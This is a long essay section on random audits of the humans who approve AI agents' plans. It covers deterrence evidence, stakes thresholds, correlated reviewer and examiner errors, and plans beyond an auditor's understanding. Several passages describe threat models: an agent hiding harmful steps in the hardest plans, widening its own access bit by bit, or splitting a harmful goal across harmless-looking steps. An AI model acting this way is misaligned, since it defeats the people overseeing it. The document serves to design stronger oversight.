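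Fernald's *The Monte Carlo Quiz* (2004) describes a method in which three die rolls decide whether there is a quiz, which part of the reading it covers and which question students must answer. The second and third rolls are like an examiner choosing parts of a plan at random. They make it risky to read only the introduction, and Fernald wanted the method to encourage deeper study as well as reading on time.

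Like sampled audits, these quizzes are random and test something the person should have read. But a teacher who tosses a coin before every class tests half of the reading assignments, while the organisation in the running example audits about 3% of approvals. A quiz also counts towards a grade that students care about, so the expected penalty for skipping the reading is much higher than it is for a reviewer under a scheme without personal consequences.

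Students can also read more without understanding more. A student who reads a chapter only to get through one question may remember little beyond its headings. To test whether random quizzes improve understanding, a researcher would have to assign some classes to take them and others to take none, then give all the classes the same demanding exam some weeks later. Quiz scores cannot be used for this comparison because the classes without quizzes have none.

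### A call centre that caught some false reports

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor, 2002) tested more directly whether workers respond to the rate of checking, using the records of a company that telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. Employees earned more if they reported more successful calls, so they had a reason to claim pledges that nobody had made. The company called some of the supposed donors back. The researchers arranged for the company to vary how many false claims it appeared to catch, and then observed whether employees made more false claims when it appeared to catch fewer.

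A significant share of the employees behaved as Becker's theory of crime predicts and cheated more when the risk of being caught fell. But a substantial proportion did not respond to the rate of checks at all. Employees who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of weaker checks.

This evidence is useful for an audit scheme because it comes from ordinary employees over a long period, and the checks covered only a sample. It suggests that some of an organisation's reviewers will adjust how carefully they read to the audit rate, while others will read carefully, or carelessly, whatever the rate is. Calculations that assume everyone needs a penalty of 90 hours will therefore overstate the pressure some reviewers need and the effect on others.

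The result also matters for how the organisation treats reviewers who fail an audit. If audits seem unfair, some conscientious reviewers may start to behave like the employees who exploited every gap. This could do more harm than the audits do good by deterring the few who skim plans, especially if most reviewers were already careful.

One large difference is that an employee who claims a false pledge knows it is false, while a reviewer who approves a plan after a quick look may believe that was enough.

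### Roads, taxes and factories

The largest effects of auditing in the field come from much higher audit rates. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before building began that their project was certain to be audited. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so the main penalties were shame and sometimes having to return the money.

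To measure theft, Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads, ask local suppliers about prices and interview villagers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. On average, 24% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. Given the size of the two groups, this implies that roughly 28% was missing in villages with a 4% chance of an audit and 20% in villages certain to be audited.

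A fifth of the money therefore disappeared even when everybody knew that the auditors were coming. Olken suggests that this was because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as poor paperwork, and seldom found evidence that would prove theft. In terms of the deterrence condition, q was close to 1 but the auditors were unlikely to catch the real offence. Officials in audited villages also adapted by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which may have been a way to benefit that auditors were less likely to challenge.

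An organisation that audits 3% of approvals resembles the villages in the control group. The experiment does not show how much would have been missing in those villages without audits, or what an audit rate of 10% or 20% would achieve. The effect may not rise evenly with the rate. If most officials needed at least a 50% chance of an audit to change their behaviour, an increase from 4% to 20% would have had almost no effect.

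Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. Sending hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but neither the invitations nor anonymous comment forms significantly reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages. Villagers had a personal interest in being paid but could leave checking the gravel to someone else. This fits the worry that colleagues will not put much pressure on a careless reviewer unless that reviewer's mistakes affect their own work.

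J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption*, a bulletin from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that auditing every project cost $500 per audit and still left the village with a net gain of $245 after all costs and transfers. The audit cost about 6% of the roughly $8,800 that a typical project received. A ten-hour audit of a three-hour plan review takes more than three times as long as the review, so auditing every approval would be far harder to justify.

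Tax authorities can vary the stated risk more finely. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Some received a letter saying that their next return would certainly be audited, some received a letter saying that half of the people in their group would be audited, and the rest received no letter. The letters led people to report more of the income that nobody else reported to the authority, and the threat of a certain audit had a stronger effect than a 50% chance. The letters had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported, since people had almost no opportunity to hide it.

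The Danish result shows that people respond to the size of a stated probability, at least between 50% and 100%. It also suggests that if software already records whether reviewers open every file a plan would change, an audit will not make them more likely to do so. An audit could still affect what reviewers think about while a file is open, which only they know.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on the auditors themselves in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose which auditor to hire. Auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

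The researchers changed the system for a random group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and other staff repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by reducing their pollution.

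This is the best field evidence that checking a sample of examiners' work is worthwhile. It does not show how much the repeated measurements achieved alone, because the auditors' pay and assignments changed too. An organisation would also find it harder to copy the check, because a technician can measure a chimney again, but a reviewer questioned by a second examiner has already practised in the first meeting. The second examiner could avoid this problem by watching a recording of that meeting, but would not learn how the reviewer would have answered a better question.

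### When people resent being checked

Checks can also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld demonstrated this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one person had 120 points and decided how many to give to another person, who received two points for each one given. The recipient could leave the choice open or impose a small minimum. The minimum ruled out the most selfish choices, but many people responded by giving less than they would have given freely. They seem to have taken the minimum as a sign of distrust.

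Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people and published the results in 2012 as *Hidden costs of control*. They found the same reaction, but it was weaker and usually did not cancel the benefit of the minimum. The reaction is therefore real, but its size depends on the participants and the circumstances, so it is hard to predict for a particular office.

The experiment also differs from an audit. One participant personally chose whether to impose the minimum on another or to trust them. A lottery that treats everyone alike, including senior staff, is less of a judgement on any individual. People may also accept a check more readily where mistakes could harm customers. Call centre employees who felt well treated did not seem to need frequent checks, which is consistent with Falk and Kosfeld's result, although nobody there tested whether the checks caused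 resentment.

Auditing approvals could discourage work that an examiner cannot easily reward. A reviewer who resents the audits may learn each plan well enough to answer questions about it, but stop telling the agent's developers about odd patterns across several plans. The audit failure rate would fall, and developers could not tell from it that the reviewer had stopped reporting these patterns.

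### How far the results transfer

Most of the field experiments involve deterring people who know they are doing wrong. An official who steals money meant for gravel chooses to do so, and can choose differently when an audit becomes likely. A reviewer may also choose to rubber-stamp, for example by skimming a plan despite having time to read it. But rubber-stamping may instead come from fatigue, which is one explanation for the falling detection rate in the Claude Code experiment, or from trust in an agent that has been right many times before.

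A tired reviewer may fail to read carefully despite wanting to. The possibility of an audit could prompt that reviewer to stop for the day or pass the plan to somebody else, but only if the organisation allows it. Misplaced trust is harder to deter, because someone who is sure of understanding a plan has no reason to fear questions about it. The team lead in the invented test-harness case, for example, was confident about a false belief. An audit might correct such a belief afterwards by showing the reviewer a mistake. This would work through learning rather than deterrence, one reviewer at a time, and would be slow with about three audits per reviewer each quarter.

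The laboratory experiments on automation bias are therefore more relevant than the much larger studies of theft. Participants had no opportunity to steal, yet students still checked more when they were held accountable for accuracy. This is some evidence that people pay more attention when they may have to explain themselves. The evidence is fragile because imposed accountability had no significant effect on the pilots, a bonus for accuracy did not help people checking AI output, and none of these studies used a small random chance of being questioned.

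How much audits help depends on why reviewers approve plans they don't understand. As a rough example, suppose reviewers give 100 of 2,000 approvals without adequate understanding, 40 because they chose to skim and 60 because of fatigue or misplaced trust. Suppose also that audits reduce deliberate skimming by 30%, about as much as guaranteed audits reduced missing money in Indonesia, and don't affect the other 60. The number falls from 100 to 88, and the failure rate from 5% to 4.4%. If all 100 had been deliberate, the number would have fallen to 70. Both reductions would probably be smaller in an organisation that audits only 3% of approvals.

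The organisation could not detect the smaller improvement from its audits. A standard test would need around 19,500 audits before the change and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The organisation could learn more from an experiment with planted errors, which are cheaper than audits and can be used to test reviewers who face no audits. It would tell a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, truthfully, that 3% of their approvals will lead to a deep audit, and tell the other half that none will. It would compare how many planted errors each half catches.

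Such an experiment needs more reviewers than most organisations have. Suppose 40 reviewers each see 12 planted errors over the quarter and, without audits, catch half of them overall. If each reviewer's results are only slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if audits raised the share of errors caught by about 18 percentage points. With 400 reviewers, it would have the same chance of detecting an increase of about 6 points. Several companies could reach 400 reviewers by pooling their results.

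The audits would have to take place as promised, and the experiment should run for more than one quarter. Reviewers who have just heard about a new audit may be careful for a few weeks, whatever its rate. By the second or third quarter they will have seen how often colleagues are called in and what happens to those who fail, so their behaviour will be better evidence of what a permanent scheme would achieve. Reviewers in the two halves will also talk to each other. Assigning each team to a single rate would reduce that problem but would require even more reviewers.

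## What a sample cannot protect against

One badly understood plan can do more harm than all the others together, even if reviewers are careful on average. If all 59 audits in the running example pass, the organisation can be 95% confident that reviewers approved no more than about 100 of the 2,000 plans without understanding them. But nobody has audited the 1,941 approvals outside the sample, and the worst plan of the quarter could be among them.

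Suppose one plan would delete the company's customer records and the backups, and its reviewer did not understand it. The auditors have a 2.95% chance of drawing that approval. With an audit sensitivity of 0.8, they have a 2.4% chance of both drawing it and detecting that the reviewer did not understand the plan. If the plan ran as soon as the reviewer approved it, even an audit that detected this would come too late to prevent the loss. Weighting the draw towards dangerous plans helps, but with the weights used earlier for database migrations, about 70 of the 100 migrations would still go unexamined. To have a 95% chance of drawing one particular plan in a simple random sample, the auditors would have to audit 1,900 of the 2,000 approvals, which would take 19,000 hours.

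The possibility of an audit may also have made the reviewer read this plan more carefully. If deterrence halves the failure rate, it might halve the chance that the reviewer misunderstood the plan, but the organisation could not tell whether it had helped in this case.

Auditors who sample from a list of approvals cannot find anything that never reached the list. The PCAOB gives an example from accounting: asking customers to confirm their debts recorded in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. Similarly, if an agent acts in a session that bypasses approval, or does something its plan did not mention, the list contains no approval of that action for auditors to check.

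### When a limit on the average is enough

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. The essay is about training AI systems. In a low-stakes situation, if a system starts to behave badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

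Christiano writes ρ for the largest difference one decision can make, k for the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on what it has done, and T for the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. If T grows 100-fold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average loss allowed per decision falls to a tenth. The limit is useful only if ρk, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For approvals, ρ is the most damage one plan can do, and k is the number of plans that go ahead before the organisation corrects its reviewing.

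Suppose no plan can cost more than $5,000 before somebody notices and reverses it. If reviewers fail to understand at most 100 plans a quarter, the quarterly loss cannot exceed $500,000, even if all of those plans are harmful. If 2% of plans are harmful and reviewers understand those as often as any others, the expected loss is at most $10,000. The organisation does not need to know which plans its reviewers misunderstood. If the audits reveal a higher failure rate than expected, it can afford the loss and can train or hire reviewers.

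This works only if people notice the damage. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand, even where no single decision matters much. For example, an agent might slightly widen its own access to company systems in each of several hundred plans, and a small loss of understanding in each approval could add up to a large loss of control.

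In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do irreversible harm. If a single plan could cost the company $500 million, a limit of 100 plans allows for possible losses of $50 billion, far more than the company is worth, so the limit offers no useful protection. The company needs to know whether the reviewer understood that particular plan, but the sample supports only a claim about the average.

Even if the dangerous plan is no harder to understand than the others, a failure rate of 5% leaves a 5% chance that its reviewer did not understand it. If one such plan comes up every quarter, there is a 64% chance that, within five years, at least one will be approved by a reviewer who did not understand it. A failed audit can help the organisation review future plans better, but the organisation may not survive long enough to do so. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) makes a similar point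 about AI systems that learn by trial and error. If some errors cannot be repaired, there is no limit to how badly an algorithm that always starts by trying things out can do in the worst case.

The organisation could set a much lower tolerable rate, but it could not verify that approvals met it. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one failure in 100,000 approvals takes about 300,000 audits with no failures. At 2,000 approvals a quarter, that means auditing every approval for more than 37 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes the same obstacle in aviation and other fields where a software fault can kill. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies,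 they would need 114 years.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for judging safety by the worst outcomes instead of the average. It cites nuclear regulators, who require several layers of protection and continual checks on the assumptions behind a safety argument.

Some disasters happen only after several bad decisions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in its argument about an AI research agent in an isolated data centre. Z is the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Limiting the agent's error rate is enough if the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one job.

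The same calculation works for approvals. Suppose a project consists of 20 plans, and reviewers have an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each one. They then have a 64% chance of misunderstanding at least one plan, but only about a 0.3% chance of misunderstanding at least five. A project that can fail only after five separate mistakes is therefore much safer than one that can fail after a single mistake. This advantage disappears if the mistakes are linked, for example because one tired reviewer approved all 20 plans. Buhl and colleagues would reset the data centre between jobs so that the agent cannot coordinate its errors across them. They accept that their argument fails where a few errors can cause great harm.

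### Harm concentrated where understanding is weakest

The $10,000 estimate assumed that reviewers understand harmful plans as often as harmless ones. But a complicated plan is harder to understand and more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose reviewers understand 1,900 routine plans and misunderstand 100 difficult ones, and 40 of the 2,000 plans are harmful. If the harmful plans are spread evenly, reviewers misunderstand two of them. If a difficult plan is ten times as likely as a routine one to be harmful, they misunderstand about 14. The failure rate is 5% in both cases, so the audits would give the same result.

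An agent that hid harmful steps could make this much worse. It would put them in the plans that reviewers were least likely to understand, and all 40 could end up among the 100. Buhl and colleagues treat this as the main danger in their argument, because a system might cause harm only where human judges cannot catch it. Nobody can reliably tell where the judges fail, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect. An organisation that assumed the same about approvals would have to treat every plan its reviewers might misunderstand as potentially the worst plan the agent could write.

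However, people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Buhl and colleagues consider it plausible that the remaining errors would be inconsequential. A reviewer who sees that a plan will affect the payment system may well slow down. But this helps only when the reviewer recognises the danger. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment accepted even a blatantly dangerous command, though they were not working on their own project.

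Years of harmless approvals can make this weakness harder to notice. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this over-reliance, so people may first notice the gap in a case where the stakes are high. A run of clean random audits could add to the false confidence if managers assume the average result also holds for unusual plans.

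### When the auditor makes the same mistake

An audit can catch a misunderstanding only if the examiner does not share it. In the invented test-harness case, a colleague found the lead's mistake in the code. If the examiner had relied on the coding agent's summary, and the agent had also written that the harness left incomplete runs out of the ranking, the lead's answer would have seemed correct.

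People can make the same mistake without getting it from the same source. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same program for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with one another. They ran the 27 programs on a million test cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, and on some tests eight failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

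Butler and Finelli calculate how much a system's estimated chance of failure depends on assuming that its programs fail independently. Suppose a system runs three programs every second and uses the majority result, and each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about one in 100.

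A reviewer and an examiner may misunderstand the same plans. If each misunderstands 5% of the 2,000 plans and their errors are independent, they will both misunderstand about 5 of them. If they find the same plans difficult, the number could be as high as 100. When they misunderstand a plan in different ways, their disagreement should come out in the meeting, so the worst case is a plan that leads both of them to the same plausible wrong answer.

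AI tools could make such cases more common. If the reviewer asks a model to explain a plan and the examiner prepares with the same model, both may pick up the same error. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but does not remove it. In medicine, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI systems.

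*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code reviewers need an external reference as well as diversity. Without a specification, a second model only compares code with code, and has no basis for noticing a requirement that nobody wrote down. An examiner should therefore start from the original request and its constraints, ideally in a document that people wrote before the agent produced its plan. If the plan can run on a copy of the system, the examiner could also ask the reviewer to predict the result, then run the plan to see whether the prediction was right. That check would not depend on what the examiner believed.

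An organisation can measure some of this overlap by giving reviewers and examiners the same plans with planted errors. Suppose reviewers miss 20 of 100 planted errors and examiners, reading the plans separately, also miss 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would have about four missed errors in common. If they have 15 in common, the examiners add much less protection than the two separate scores suggest. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a similar comparison for doctors and AI systems, but only where somebody can establish the right answer. Planted errors meet that condition, but the test cannot cover errors that nobody would recognise, because nobody could plant them.

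### Plans beyond the auditor's understanding

As agents become more capable, some of their plans will be too difficult for any available examiner to assess. An examiner might not know, for instance, whether a new method of compressing a database could corrupt it under heavy load. If the reviewer explains the plan fluently and the examiner finds nothing wrong with the explanation, the approval passes the audit, but this shows only that the two people agree.

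Auditing more approvals cannot reveal a reviewer's misunderstanding of a plan that the examiners don't understand either. Suppose that 30 of the 2,000 plans are too difficult for every examiner, and that the examiners pass all 30. The audit's sensitivity for those plans is zero, so even if the examiners audited every approval in the quarter, they would find no failures among the 30. The organisation would take this as evidence that the reviewers understood those plans.

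When nobody in the meeting can deal with a question, Bodkin and colleagues let auditors call in an expert or drop that line of questioning. Dropping it is reasonable for a side issue in a research project, but not when the question is whether a dangerous plan will work. Examiners should be able to record that they could not examine a plan, and the organisation should count this as a failure, as financial auditors do with items they cannot test. If the examiners were unable to examine 30 of the 2,000 plans, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 59% of the time.

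AI systems might help examiners with work they cannot judge alone. Buhl and colleagues discuss debate, in which one AI system challenges another's answer and a person judges a small part of the argument rather than all of it. An examiner might not follow a 50-page migration plan but could settle a narrow dispute about the order of two steps. One obstacle is that an argument may contain a flaw that neither system can find in a practical amount of computing time. Buhl and colleagues hope a new form of debate will avoid this, but say their overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

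### Auditing every plan above a threshold

If one plan could do irreversible harm, the most direct response is to audit it before it runs. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to examine an item individually, outside the sample, if they cannot justify the risk of relying on a sample for it. For example, an error in that item alone might exceed the total error the auditor is willing to tolerate.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that better detection and recovery cannot substitute for prevention when an agent can do irreversible harm. This result depends on the assumption that no reviewer can intercept the irreversible action. An audit that holds the plan is meant to make interception possible, so it counts as prevention in the paper's terms, while an audit after the plan has run does not.

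Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 plans have at least one irreversible step. The organisation audits all 40 before they run and draws 59 of the other 1,960 at random. At 10 hours per audit, the cost is:

| Group | Plans | Audits | Hours | Share of review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 40 | 40 | 400 | 7% |
| All others | 1,960 | 59 | 590 | 10% |
| Total | 2,000 | 99 | 990 | 17% |

Examiners would work about 840 of those hours, so the organisation would need two examiners instead of one. They should take the irreversible plans first, since only those are waiting.

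If reviewers did not understand four of the 40 plans, the examiners would catch about three of those plans before they ran. The 59 random audits alone would catch one such plan about every ten or eleven quarters. The examiners would also wrongly fail about two reviewers who did understand, which would delay sound plans. Having another examiner audit each plan again would take 400 more hours. This second audit would catch most of what the first missed if the two examiners made independent mistakes, but far less if the plan itself was misleading.

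These audits can be simpler because reviewers can have plenty of notice. Cramming spoils an audit that measures the failure rate, but when an audit is there to protect a plan that hasn't run yet, the organisation mainly needs the reviewer to understand the plan before it runs, so studying the night before is welcome. An audit that is certain to happen also needs little extra penalty for failure. With the figures used earlier, losing about 2.7 hours to a failed audit is enough to make careful reading worthwhile, and a reviewer who has to reread the plan loses about three.

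The examiner's preparation may be as valuable as the meeting, because someone who spends six hours studying a plan may find a dangerous step that the reviewer understood and wrongly accepted. The examiner should report such a flaw even if the reviewer passes. But examiners miss errors too, so the plans could still contain dangerous steps even if all 40 were audited.

The organisation has to weight the two groups' results because it sampled the groups at different rates. If two of the 40 audits in one group fail and one of the 59 in the other does, the estimated failure rate for all 2,000 approvals is 1.8%, rather than the 3% it would get without weighting.

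The organisation can also calculate roughly where to set the threshold. Suppose that 2% of plans are harmful, that reviewers misunderstand 5% of those, and that examiners catch 80% of the misunderstandings and stop the plans. An audit then has a 0.08% chance of preventing harm. If it takes 10 hours at $100 an hour, it is worthwhile when the harm would cost more than $1.25 million. If reviewers misunderstand 30% of harmful plans, because those plans are harder to understand, the threshold falls to about $210,000. The organisation will have to guess these percentages, and a company that could not survive the loss should set its threshold lower.

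Sorting the plans creates another way to fail. If somebody wrongly classes four irreversible plans as reversible, they join the 1,960, and the auditors have only about an 11% chance of drawing even one of them. A second person could spend two minutes checking each plan's classification, which would take 67 hours a quarter. Enforcing the threshold with permissions would be safer. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend independent verification for high-risk actions, with the decision about what is authorised kept outside the model. For example, the agent could have no permission to delete backups until the plan had passed its audit, so a misclassified plan would stop at that step.

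### Making plans smaller, reversible or simpler

Splitting a plan makes each part easier to examine. In the earlier example, an examiner had time to ask about 4 of a plan's 12 important parts. If the agent divided the work into three plans of four parts each, an examiner could ask about all 12, but the three audits might take 30 hours instead of 10.

Splitting can also hide how the parts affect one another. Twelve parts form 66 pairs, and only 18 fall within the same smaller plan. A reviewer who sees one plan at a time could miss a problem in any of the other 48. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how an attacker can spread a harmful goal across steps that each look harmless. Splitting might also put every piece below the audit threshold. Somebody therefore has to review the whole sequence, and the organisation should base the level of audit on what the combined plans could do.

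Making steps reversible lowers ρ, which can turn a high-stakes plan into a low-stakes one. An agent moving a customer database could copy the records, switch 1% of customers to the new server, wait a week and then move the rest. The company would keep the old database for another month. This takes extra storage and time, and somebody has to check the new records while the old ones still exist. If a fault appears after two months, when the old database is gone, the step was not reversible in practice. Some actions, such as sending customers' private data to a stranger, cannot be made reversible.

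The organisation can also refuse a plan that no auditor can examine, and ask the agent for one that people can follow. In Plaut's model, a cautious system chooses between acting and doing nothing. It experiments only when a case is similar enough to familiar ones to rule out a catastrophe. The model's guarantee is most useful when a few measurements describe each case. A software plan may differ from earlier plans in hundreds of ways, so people would have to judge whether it was familiar enough.

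Refusing 30 of 2,000 plans would affect only 1.5% of the work, but those plans could be the most valuable ones, since an agent is most useful where it can do something its users cannot. The simpler replacements may be slower or less effective, and a competitor may accept the originals. The loss will grow if agents improve faster than auditors, putting managers under more pressure to let examiners pass plans they do not understand.
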